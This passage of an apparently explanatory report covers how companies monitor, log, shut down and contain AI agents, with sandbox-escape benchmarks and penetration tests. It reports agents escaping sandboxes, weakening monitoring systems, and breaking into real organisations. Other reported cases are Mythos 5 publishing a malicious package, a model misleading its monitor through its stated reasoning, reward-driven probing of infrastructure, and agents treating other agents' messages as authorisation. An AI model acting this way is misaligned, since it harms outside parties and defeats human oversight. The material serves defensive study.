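| 0.1% | 10 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 40 | 17% |
| 1% | 100 | 83 | 17 | 40 | 68% |

When 0.1% of actions are harmful, about five in six blocks are mistakes. This is tolerable if the agent only has to retry once after a mistaken block, but not if every block pages an engineer. If the classifier's errors are independent, its chance of catching all ten harmful actions is 0.83¹⁰ ≈ 16%. It will therefore probably allow at least one harmful action in a run of this length, and the damage will then depend on what the agent can reach.

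People would do worse at this volume. In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89.0%. Testers refused only six of the 116 it allowed, so using both would have raised the share caught to 89.6%. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode, possibly based on the work they were doing.

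Anthropic sells the product it is evaluating, but it still tells users to check high-stakes changes to production themselves instead of relying on auto mode. Trębacz and colleagues also warn against treating automated review as a guarantee. Their reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions in a synthetic test, but it doesn't check anything that happens inside the sandbox.

### Logs that the agent can't change

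When review fails, a company needs a record of what happened. OpenAI's minimum for each action includes:

- the person or system that started the task, and the agent that acted
- the relevant context and policy
- the tool used and the destination
- any approval, and whether a control allowed or refused the action
- the result and its practical effect

Ordinary security software records that a program started, a file changed or a connection opened. OpenAI (2026) adds logs from its coding agent, Codex. These record the user's prompts, approval decisions, tool results and the network proxy's decisions. If an alert shows that Codex installed an unfamiliar package, the logs can help show whether the developer asked for it. At OpenAI, a separate AI agent assembles this history, and the security team reviews the agent's analysis. Because the logs can hold private code and customer data, OpenAI recommends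 recording no more sensitive content than an investigation needs.

An agent that can write to its own logs could erase evidence, even by accident while clearing old files. Likewise, an agent that can change the alerts built on those logs could disable them. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had weakened an internal monitoring system during two coding tasks, and that the company had no satisfying explanation.

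CoSAI recommends storing logs where the agent has no write access and making any alteration detectable. One method is a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and each entry's hash also covers the one before it:

hashₙ = H(entryₙ, hashₙ₋₁)

If someone changes entry 50, its hash and every later hash will no longer match. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute the chain, so the company should also publish some of the hashes somewhere independent.

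### Why a refused attempt should raise an alarm

Anthropic points out that when a poisoned tool result leads an agent to leak data, the log contains only a successful, authorised request. A refused attempt is much easier to notice, and it can come before a successful one, because agents tend to try another route when blocked.

CoSAI advises companies to raise alerts on refused connections, refused credential requests, repeated policy violations and any attempt to change the sandbox's settings. A single refusal often has an innocent cause, such as a missing entry on an allowlist. If the same service refuses fifty agents within an hour, that deserves investigation, but a company will notice the pattern only if it compares runs. Anthropic did not learn that its models had broken into outside systems during tests until it reviewed old runs, and said that monitoring the logs in real time would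 have revealed the problem sooner.

### Activity that strong isolation hides

Many companies install endpoint detection and response software, which watches the programs and files on each computer for signs of an attack. When Claude Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, this software detects the virtual machine as a single process and can't inspect anything inside it.

Anthropic lets administrators retrieve Cowork's event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. A company can also record traffic at a proxy outside a virtual machine and watch for changes to the folders shared between the virtual machine and the computer. Those records would survive if an agent took control of the virtual machine, but they wouldn't show which program inside it was responsible. A company that has to monitor every endpoint may therefore have a reason to choose a weaker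 sandbox that gives it more visibility.

### Stopping an agent and withdrawing its access

Ending an agent's process doesn't cancel a token it has already passed to another service, and cancelling the token doesn't stop a job already under way. OpenAI therefore treats stopping an agent and revoking its authority as separate operations. For the coding agent, a complete shutdown would go as follows:

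1. **Suspend the agent.** The harness stops running tool calls. Freezing the process is better than deleting it, because its memory and files are evidence.
2. **Stop issuing credentials.** A restarted agent, or another copy of it, then can't obtain a new token.
3. **Revoke existing credentials.** The code host cancels the agent's tokens and open sessions. Some services can't cancel a token early, and responders then have to block its use until it expires.
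4. **End delegated work.** Responders stop any sub-agents, scheduled jobs and test runs on other machines, and check that they have really stopped.
5. **Preserve evidence.** They copy logs, disks and messages before anyone cleans up.
6. **Restore the state.** They reverse the agent's changes, replace exposed secrets, and rebuild any machine the agent may have controlled.

Responders can begin stopping agents hours before they remove the access those agents created, as happened at OpenAI in July 2026. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders began stopping the hacking test more than seven hours before they deleted an administrator account that an agent had created on 19 July. In the first hours of 20 July, they also disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

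If responders had deleted the files that agents had stored with an outside service without preserving them as evidence, the connection with Hugging Face's investigation might have taken longer to find.

OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the main model's family, but it found and stopped another version on 29 July. A company can't stop an agent it doesn't know is running, so shutdown depends partly on an up-to-date inventory of running agents.

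OpenAI advises revoking only as much authority as is needed to contain the problem, so that other work can continue. It also advises rehearsing the response before giving agents broad autonomy, and its suggested drills include a compromised tool and an attempted transfer of sensitive data.

### Circuit breakers and rate limits

A circuit breaker is a rule that suspends an agent automatically when its activity crosses a threshold. CoSAI recommends one that responds to unusual patterns of access, so that the agent stops before it can use a stolen credential elsewhere. Claude Code's limits of three blocks in a row and 20 in a session work in the same way, and Anthropic's false-alarm rate gives a sense of how often they would stop an innocent agent:

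probability that three given harmless actions are all blocked = 0.004³ ≈ 0.00000006

harmless actions before 20 false alarms, on average = 20 ÷ 0.004 = 5,000

The first figure assumes that errors are independent, but an agent often retries similar actions, so the real probability is higher. Even so, three blocks in a row usually mean that something needs attention. Twenty blocks over a very long session may only reflect its length, so a threshold based on the share of actions blocked would suit such sessions better.

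A rate limit caps how much an agent can do in a given time, and so limits the damage before anyone responds:

actions before the stop = actions per hour × hours to respond

On 19 July, responders took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the test. At 2.7 actions a minute, the average during the attack on Hugging Face, an agent or group of agents could take about 890 actions in that time. A limit of ten outgoing messages an hour would allow about 55. But one message can carry a customer database, so the company also has to limit what each message can contain and where it can go.

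### Actions that someone can undo

Slow detection matters less when the company can reverse what the agent did. An agent can save an email as a draft, move a file to a recovery folder instead of deleting it, or schedule a payment for the next day. A mistake then does harm only if nobody notices it in time. Auto mode applies this idea to code. Before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved changes, the classifier receives the project's current status so it can account for what would be lost.

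Once an agent discloses private information, the disclosure can't be undone. A company can replace a leaked password, but it can't make a stranger forget a medical record or a secret design. Controls on private data therefore have to work before the data leaves. For a deleted file, a good backup and a prompt alert may be enough. Payments fall in between, since banks can sometimes recall them.

### What laboratories changed during 2026

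Anthropic made auto mode the default for its own staff in Claude Code. Anthropic reports that in one long session, Claude tried to end processes across roughly 2,000 groups of containers and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of chips. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. Anthropic also added a category of actions that auto mode's classifier is designed never to approve, including sending code or secrets to an outside party. Users who want such an action have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

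OpenAI made larger changes, because its monitors for misbehaving models had not been running on the tests that led to the July incident. By late October, OpenAI was monitoring every reinforcement learning run (training by reward) and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. To save computing power, the system starts with cheap checks:

1. Small detectors look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. A random 5% of what they don't flag also goes to the next stage, in case they miss unfamiliar problems.
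2. A reviewer model reads the agent's recent reasoning and tool use.
3. An investigating agent can read the full history and run code in a sandbox.
4. For sensitive work, an automated investigation compares that history with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person.

These monitors run alongside the agent without delaying its actions. OpenAI doesn't lower a model's reward when the monitors flag its reasoning, because the model could learn to hide misconduct instead of stopping it.

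OpenAI's new response rules address the delays of May to July, when staff saw warnings but let the test continue. The most serious alerts now page staff at any hour. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The company is also adding tripwires, which are decoys that no legitimate task should touch, and building a tool to halt every test of a given kind across the company. A new protocol will specify who may pause work and who may approve restarting it.

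OpenAI replayed the July incident through the new monitors. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. The replay is a favourable test because OpenAI expanded the system with that incident in mind.

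Better evidence comes from a real case in September, when a model in training reached the internet through a misconfigured network service. The monitors flagged the access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for its frontier models while it strengthened containment. At the average rate of the Hugging Face attack, an agent could take about 50 actions in those 18 minutes, so even this response would come too late to stop a quick leak.

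False alarms still limit how widely OpenAI can respond this quickly. In October, it called staff around the clock only for alerts from frontier training. Alerts from most other work reached staff only during office hours, and OpenAI had turned off such calls for its employees' use of Codex. It was still developing a safeguard that would automatically pause an agent's work if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

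## How well do the boundaries hold when tested?

Monitoring can be too slow to stop a quick leak, so the boundary has to hold before anyone reacts. The most direct way to test this is to tell a capable agent to try to break out.

### Eighteen containers with a planted weakness

In March 2026 the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, released SandboxEscapeBench. AISI calls it the first benchmark to systematically measure whether agents can break out of their sandboxes (*Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*). *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) describes the design and results.

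In each of 18 tasks, an agent can run commands inside a container and has to read a hidden string stored outside it. The agent knows that it is in a container and should escape, but is not told what is wrong with the container. The container and the string are both inside a virtual machine, which still separates an agent that succeeds from the testers' computers.

The testers planted a known weakness in one of three layers of software:

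- **Orchestration (four tasks):** the software that manages containers across many machines. One task involves an account with too many permissions.
- **Runtime (eight tasks):** the software that runs each container, and its settings. Several tasks give the container administrative powers it doesn't need.
- **Kernel (six tasks):** the host's kernel, often an old version with a published flaw.

Experts rated the tasks from 1 (under ten minutes) to 5 (one or two hours) by how long a professional familiar with container escapes would need. Nine models made five attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The table shows the overall results for five of the models.

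| Model | Successful escapes | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 40–60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 39–59% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27% | 19–37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 11–27% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16% | 9–24% |

GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 escaped in 40% of runs at difficulty 3, and no model escaped at difficulty 4 or 5. Opus 4.5 escaped in 49% of its 90 runs overall, or about 44, and 14 of those escapes came at difficulty 3. That leaves about 30 escapes in the 30 runs on the six easiest tasks, so it must have escaped in all or nearly all of them. These tasks matter most in practice because they reproduce settings that developers choose for convenience, such as letting a container write to the host's folders.

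Help Net Security's *Breaking out* points out that every successful escape used a known misconfiguration or a published flaw. Careful configuration and timely software updates would therefore have stopped them. Because the testers planted only known weaknesses, the benchmark can't measure how well models find new ones.

While the test was being developed, the models escaped in four ways that the testers had missed, two of which used default login details left on the virtual machine. Specialists in container escapes left these gaps in a test they designed themselves, so an ordinary development team will probably leave similar ones.

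### What a bigger budget buys

The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each tenfold increase in budget added a similar number of percentage points. Many runs cost about $1, so an attacker could afford hundreds of attempts. Marchand and colleagues warn against concluding that a weakness is safe just because a model with a small budget failed to exploit it.

A model can also score low because it refuses or stops early. GPT-5.2 did much worse than the older GPT-5, and Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. But GPT-5.2 also stopped before its budget ran out in 92% of its failures, and it wrote something resembling a refusal in about 46% of its runs. A different prompt might have produced a higher score.

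Within two months of publication, the team tested four newer models with a budget of 100 million tokens, 40 times the original. Claude Mythos Preview escaped at least once in each of the 18 tasks. The success rates in this table assume that each model made the full 90 runs.

| Model | Failed runs | Failures in which the sandbox crashed | Implied success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 14 | 84% |
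| GPT-5.4 Pro | 30 | 19 | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31 | 20 | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 32 | 15 | 64% |

The larger budget accounts for some of the improvement. In the crashed runs, the agent broke its own sandbox while attempting an exploit and could not continue. A crash in a real deployment would at least attract attention, but on a shared server it could also interrupt other customers' work.

These rates don't predict how often agents would escape from a well-defended system, because the testers planted the weaknesses and nobody was monitoring the agents. But the agents had no web search or lasting memory, and better-equipped ones might do more. Marchand and colleagues conclude that developers should treat an ordinary Docker container as insufficient. They cite NCSC advice that a hypervisor is the minimum, with a container inside it to remove unneeded privileges.

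Models have also escaped from sandboxes that had no planted weaknesses. CoSAI describes a test, reported by Anthropic in April 2026, in which a simulated user asked Mythos Preview to leave its container and send a message. The model gained broad internet access from a system that should have reached only a few services, and a researcher learned of it from an unexpected email. Anthropic notes that the model did not reach its own weights or any internal system. In August, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, escaped an evaluation sandbox to fetch benchmark answers from GitHub.

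CoSAI also reports a test of nine frontier models against a hardened sandbox. Some found a gap in the sandbox's system-call filter that Linux's documentation had warned about for a decade. Newer models tried the standard attacks more thoroughly but missed this gap, perhaps because of safety training. One test can't establish the cause, and an attacker could choose a model without such training.

### Virtual machines and coding tools

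*VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Trail of Bits, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber repeatedly escaped an off-the-shelf virtual machine, even after updates, but did not escape Firecracker, which exposes much less software to attack. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports seven findings by Pillar Security in four coding tools. In almost every case, the agent only had to write something that trusted software outside the sandbox later ran or treated as safe.

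In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) introduces the first finding with "It won't work", which is too broad because Firecracker also runs virtual machines. The difference between the two results supports removing every feature the agent doesn't need, since even a virtual display adds code it can attack. Firecracker's result comes from one tester working for a limited time, and the agent did crash the host.

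Patching quickly is harder than it sounds. The test machine ran an older Linux release that gets fixes late, and it never got some fixes because nobody had labelled them as security fixes. Trail of Bits therefore recommends a release with rapid updates. CoSAI suggests requirements that a company can check: no known exploitable flaws in any software that enforces isolation, a measured deadline for patches, and a named substitute control whenever a patch is delayed.

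Patches can't fix undiscovered flaws, so Trail of Bits recommends limiting how long an agent can run and giving every run a fresh environment. A time limit would have mattered in its own test, where the agent worked for about 12 hours at a stretch.

The coding-tool findings show why tests should cover every program that trusts the agent's output. Vendors fixed five of the seven problems, while Google downgraded the two in its Antigravity tool because it considered them difficult to exploit. Cohen and colleagues advise buyers to ask which files an agent can write, which programs outside the sandbox trust those files, and which local services the agent can contact. For the agent fixing the parser bug, the answers would include the developer's editor, the version-control software and the server that builds the project, all of which a test limited to the agent's own process would miss.

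### What penetration testers found in commercial agents

In a penetration test, security specialists attack a system with its owner's permission. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests that IBM Research carried out in 2025. One was on an assistant that analysed and fixed bugs reported on GitHub, and the other was on a product that let customers build and publish tool-using chatbots.

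In both products, the testers ran their own commands on the company's servers. Both products executed agents' code with excessive privileges, weak isolation and unrestricted outbound connections. The testers could reach copies of other customers' repositories through the first product. In the second, they found internal certificates, internal addresses and data left behind by earlier sessions.

The companies had safeguards, but each had a gap that the testers could use.

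| Safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| User approval | Attackers could hide instructions in a bug report that the agent read but a person viewing the page couldn't see |
| A list of permitted commands | Some permitted commands could start other programs |
| The model's caution | The model recognised that some code might be unsafe and ran it anyway |
| Existing monitoring | It looked for attacks from outside, but the agent's actions came from a trusted internal service |

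The developers of the bug-fixing assistant told the testers that anyone who tagged a bug report for the agent was consenting to whatever it did. This makes approval useless as a check, because the user approves the work before knowing what the agent will do.

Two tests from 2025 can't establish how common these faults are across the industry, but they show that a formal review process doesn't reliably remove well-known ones. Eykholt and colleagues also examined OpenClaw, the assistant in the gym case, as it stood in February 2026. It had many allowlists and could run tools in containers, but its main session ran without a sandbox by default. Its rules also applied at several levels, with a complicated order of precedence, so users could easily misconfigure them. Eykholt and colleagues think most developers need hardened sandboxes that they can add with a simple call, because few are experts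 in securing agents.

### Checking that forbidden actions fail

A simple test would reveal many of these faults. CoSAI argues that security controls need unit tests, which are small automatic checks of individual pieces of code. Before the parser agent starts, a script in the same sandbox could attempt the following.

| Attempt | Required result |
|---|---|
| Connect to the approved package source | Succeeds |
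| Connect to a site that isn't on the allowlist | Fails and raises an alert |
| Read a decoy credential file outside the workspace | Fails and raises an alert |
| Write a file outside the workspace | Fails and raises an alert |
| Merge a harmless test change with the agent's credential | The code host refuses |

The first attempt has to succeed because a broken network would stop the second even if the sandbox's restrictions didn't work. The check should also fail if a refusal raises no alert. The script needs no model and takes seconds, so it is practical to run before every job.

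A fixed test script covers only the routes its author thought of. Ziv Karliner, Pillar's chief executive, recommends in SC Media that companies also test what an agent does when its task is blocked, a tool fails or untrusted text tries to redirect it. He also advises them to confirm that controls stop violations, and to rehearse cancelling credentials and shutting the agent down. He says companies should have this evidence before they give an agent more autonomy.

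The software that runs such tests also needs testing. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes SandboxEval, which checks an open-source testing framework for data leaks, unauthorised file changes and unwanted network access. The paper also describes RedCode, which tests in more than 4,000 cases whether agents will run or write risky code. RedCode is useful for comparing models, but an agent's refusal to run dangerous code doesn't show that the sandbox would have stopped it.

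Companies have to repeat these tests even when the boundary hasn't changed. No model escaped SandboxEscapeBench's hardest containers in the original tests, but Mythos Preview escaped all of them within months, with a larger budget. Karliner recommends rerunning the relevant tests after any material change to the model, tools, connections or permissions. New flaws become public between such changes, so companies also need regular automated tests.

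CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* describes continuous testing in which the security company runs attacking agents against its own defences. None has escaped so far. This is encouraging, but it would be more informative if the number of attempts were reported, because ten runs without an escape are much weaker evidence than ten thousand.

### Two layers with a shared weakness

CrowdStrike attributes its record to seven independent layers of control. Independence matters more than the number. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of two layers fails in 1% of attacks. If their failures are independent, then

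probability that both fail = 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

Now suppose that a shared cause, such as a flaw in a kernel that both layers depend on, disables both in 0.5% of attacks. In the remaining 99.5%, each layer fails separately about 0.5% of the time, so its overall failure rate is still 1%:

probability that both fail = 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.005² ≈ 0.005, or 1 in 200

Testing either layer alone would give the same result as before, but an attack is now 50 times as likely to get through both. The next table keeps each layer's failure rate at 1% and changes the number of layers or the frequency of the shared cause.

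| Number of layers | How often the shared cause disables all of them | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Never | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two | 0.5% of attacks | About 1 in 200 |
| Three | 0.5% of attacks | About 1 in 200 |
| Two | 0.1% of attacks | About 1 in 925 |

A third layer adds almost no protection if it has the same weakness as the first two. Making failures from that shared weakness rarer helps a great deal. For example, a network filter and a log that both run inside the sandbox may fail together if an agent takes control of the sandbox, but a credential proxy or a log on another machine would keep working. Two controls can also fail together if they share an administrator's password, a settings file or an underlying model.

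The calculation treats each attack as a single attempt. But an agent that gets past one layer can keep working on the next, so the chance of complete failure grows with time. Independent layers still help, because a breach of the first can raise an alarm while the second is holding.

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2026) proposes a design that removes the host as a common cause of failure. It pairs each agent's virtual machine with a second one that handles all its network and storage traffic. The processor isolates the two machines from each other and from the host, so an attacker who takes over the agent's machine or the host doesn't automatically control the traffic checks. Both machines still depend on the same processor and firmware, which remain a possible common cause of failure.

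### Scoring a sandbox from 0 to 4

Buyers could compare sandboxes more easily if each had a score. Anthropic rates its own sandbox tool "good", containers "setup dependent", and gVisor and virtual machines "excellent" if set up correctly. These ratings cover general isolation methods, so they don't show whether a particular product has an open network or exposed credentials.

SharedContext's *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, a public project from March 2026, scores products on seven layers: compute isolation, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control of actions, and logging. Each layer gets a strength score from 0 to 4, based on criteria in the taxonomy, and a separate score from 0 to 3 for how finely an operator can set the rules.

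| Strength | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing enforces a limit | An open network |
| 1 | Code in the sandbox can ignore or reverse the limit | A proxy setting that programs may disregard |
| 2 | Separate software enforces the limit, but an operator can change it | An ordinary container |
| 3 | The kernel enforces the limit, and nobody can relax it during the session | macOS's Seatbelt |
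| 4 | The hardware enforces the limit, or the protected thing isn't in the sandbox | A microVM, or a sandbox with no network device |

The project also has rules for deciding whether a product addresses a threat. According to TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, protection against data theft requires at least 2 for files, network and credentials. The published strength scores give these results:

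| Product | Files | Network | Credentials | Meets the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B, a cloud sandbox | 4 | 2 | 1 | No |
| Claude Code on a user's computer | 3 | 3 | 1 | No |
| nono, a local sandbox | 3 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| E2B with Warden, a policy tool | 4 | 2 | 2 | Yes |

E2B isolates code in microVMs, but the agent can still read any secrets the customer gives it. The taxonomy is most useful for exposing gaps like this, which readers would miss if told only that a product "runs in a microVM."

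The scores for combined products are less convincing. The taxonomy takes the higher of the two products' scores in each layer, which assumes they work as well together as they do separately. It also ignores most shared causes of failure. SharedContext covers one of them by capping the score of any control enforced inside the sandbox at the score of the sandbox's own isolation.

Claude Code's scores of 3 are also debatable. Under the taxonomy's rules, the strength score can be at most 1 if the agent has any way to leave the restrictions. By default, Claude can ask to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox, so a 3 seems to fit only if an administrator has turned this option off.

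A strength score measures how hard a rule is to bypass, so a badly chosen rule can still score well. For example, making the network rule harder to bypass would not have prevented January's leak from Claude Cowork, because the leak went through an approved address.

TechRadar also points out that no layer covers what happens after containment fails, such as automatic shutdown or replacement of credentials, and that the logging score leaves out how quickly a warning reaches someone who can act on it. A company could therefore buy a product that scores high in every layer and still respond too late to a failure.

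Most of the published scores are based on product documentation. SharedContext calls such scores preliminary and says that those of 3 or more ideally need hands-on tests. The project supplies a program that can test some claims on a running sandbox. People without access to the sandbox often can't produce even a preliminary score. When Coder's chief executive tried to score the environment that OpenAI's agents escaped in July, the public accounts he used did not cover its file boundary or resource limits.

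## How does containment relate to alignment?

A sandbox's score says nothing about the model running inside it. Two companies could use the same sandbox with the same settings, one with a model that stops when a task is blocked and the other with a model that looks for a way round. The second company is more likely to have an incident. Alignment changes what a model tends to do, and containment changes what it can do. For any one kind of harmful action, the two combine like this:

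probability of harm = probability that the agent attempts it × probability that the boundary lets the attempt through

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent fixing the parser bug tries to send out private code in 1% of its tasks, and that the sandbox fails to stop 1% of those attempts. Code then leaks in one task in 10,000. Better training lowers the first probability, and a better sandbox lowers the second. If either probability is close to 1, almost all the protection has to come from the other layer, and both situations occurred in 2026.

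### A deceived employee and an obliging model

In a phishing exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, an employee pasted a prompt that looked like routine set-up instructions into Claude Code. Claude sent out the employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs, so the probability that it would attempt this was about 96%.

Claude was helping the person it was supposed to help, so its intentions were not the problem. Anthropic's model-layer defences check for instructions that conflict with what the user wants, but these instructions came from the user.

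Anthropic's conclusion that only limits on the environment could have prevented this is slightly too strong, because a model could learn to question any request to send credentials to a stranger, whoever makes it. But an attacker can disguise the request, and a sandbox that hides the credential file protects it even if the model is fooled.

After the exercise, Anthropic staff posted the working prompt in the company's Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The company then added a distinctive string to the thread so that it would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

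### Harm through access the task requires

In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet, which the testers had deliberately let it access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) reports that agents in the institute's tests created fake online identities to gain improper access to real people and companies. Blocking internet access would have prevented these actions but also ended the test.

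As CoSAI points out, the agent that cancelled a stranger's gym class also used a booking site it was allowed to reach. Narrowing permissions can remove much of this risk, but only up to the point where it blocks something the task needs. The parser agent has to write code, so no sandbox can stop it from writing a harmful fix. The company then depends on the model's behaviour and on the person who reviews the change.

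### Six runs out of 141,006

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. On 23 July, Anthropic stopped all its own hacking tests and began checking them for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Across six of them, Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The two that Anthropic had reached by the time of the report had not noticed the break-ins.

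6 ÷ 141,006 ≈ 0.004%, or about one run in 23,500

This rate depends on both how often a test had an open connection and how often Claude misused one, so it doesn't measure containment or alignment separately. The review also missed some transcripts. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, and then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds without finding another as serious.

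The same outside partner had built all four tests. Each told Claude to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden string. The prompts said that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. None of the prompts said which systems were off limits. Four models were involved:

- **An early version of Opus 4.6** accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the harness was misconfigured and didn't let it. It tried to give up seven more times. It also broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's personal information.
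- **Opus 4.7** attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional one, in four separate runs. It recognised that the company was real and assumed that it was part of the exercise.
- **An internal research model** broke into one outside company's application, then realised that the company was real and stopped.
- **Mythos 5** published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Claude used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

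In July, Anthropic said the first three incidents it found were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew that view in September after concluding that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

### Did Mythos 5 really think it was in a simulation?

Anthropic's researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual tool results from the incident. The copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such signs in only about 1% of its steps. The model could evidently interpret this evidence, but did so differently once it was committed to a plan, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning.

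The researchers also edited the transcript and let the model continue from there. When they added stronger evidence that the internet was real, just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, the share of replays in which the model stated that it was real rose from about 11% to 88%. The model still went ahead about 45% of the time, much as before. When they added a line stating that the machine was on the public internet, the model abandoned that approach in every replay, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

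Reminders helped, but their effect faded quickly. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a message restating the limits of the task was the last thing it read, but in only 40% when the message came three turns earlier. A harness could therefore repeat the limits at every step with little overhead, but the model still continued in one replay in ten even when the reminder came last.

A notice on the company's system saying that access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which Opus 4.7 touched the system from about 69% to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero. Proof that the company was real made almost no difference, because the model already believed it was. The internal research model's decision to stop was partly luck, since it backed away only about 5.5% of the time when the researchers replayed that moment.

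Mythos 5's reasoning also misled a second model, one of Anthropic's monitors, which reads transcripts afterwards. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the claim that everything was simulated. Without that reasoning in the transcripts, it flagged about 50%. A supervisor that reads an agent's explanations can thus share the agent's mistake, but explanations don't affect a blocked network connection. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can halt a run, reliably caught the behaviour.

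Anthropic then built simulated versions of these situations and tested other models in them. One simulation checked whether a model would do something severely harmful to win an impossible hacking exercise, and another checked whether a model would try to leave its sandbox to finish a coding task.

| Model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Attempts to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
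| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The two newest models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did severe harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Still, the results are a reason not to rely on alignment alone. In the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 behaved far worse than earlier models, and Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed how serious the problem was.

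### What OpenAI's training rewarded

OpenAI's July incident involved both a gap in the containment boundary and a model inclined to use it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names four patterns of misalignment: cheating to obtain a reward, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents.

Reinforcement learning had strengthened some of these habits. In one training task, an agent had to save a social media post with a particular update time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent explored its surroundings, found that its browser had administrator rights, and used them to change the time. It received a positive reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that this kind of infrastructure probing increased during one of the training runs that contributed to the main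 model in the incident.

Unauthorised communication probably had a more innocent cause. OpenAI trains models to divide work among several agents through an official tool, and it believes the models carried this habit over to tasks where the tool was switched off. Over the same run, the total rate of unauthorised messages stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

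Agents also trusted one another too readily. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, reasoning that its instructions didn't cover a real company. Another agent then posted a go-ahead on a message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated it as authorisation. Other agents read the same board and refused to take part, so training had not entirely removed the model's tendency to refuse such actions.

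OpenAI afterwards measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure during the same kind of hacking test. With the harness and system prompt OpenAI uses in its products, the rate could be more than 100 times lower than with the light prompts it gives research models. The technical report calls these experiments preliminary, and it refers to ChatGPT's harness in one passage and the harness of Codex, the coding agent, in another. The figure is relative, so it doesn't show how often the model still misbehaved.

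Even a real 100-fold reduction has limits when many agents run at once. In the earlier example of 1,200 agents that could share discoveries, a 0.5% chance of escape for each agent made at least one escape 99.8% likely. If the better harness cuts each agent's chance to 0.005%, then

probability that at least one gets out = 1 − 0.99995¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 6%

A laboratory that ran 100 such tests would still almost certainly see an escape. The production harness would have made the July incident much less likely, but it could not have replaced the boundary.

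### From AI boxing to AI control

Researchers discussed how to contain an AI, usually under the name AI boxing, well before today's agents existed. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined the "oracle", an imagined AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. One difficulty is that a very capable system might use its answers to manipulate the people who read them.

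*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) summarises Bostrom's two classes of methods for controlling a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human. Capability control limits what the AI can do, for instance by boxing it or by setting tripwires that shut it down. Motivation selection shapes its goals, for instance by building in ethical principles. This distinction is close to the one between containment and alignment.

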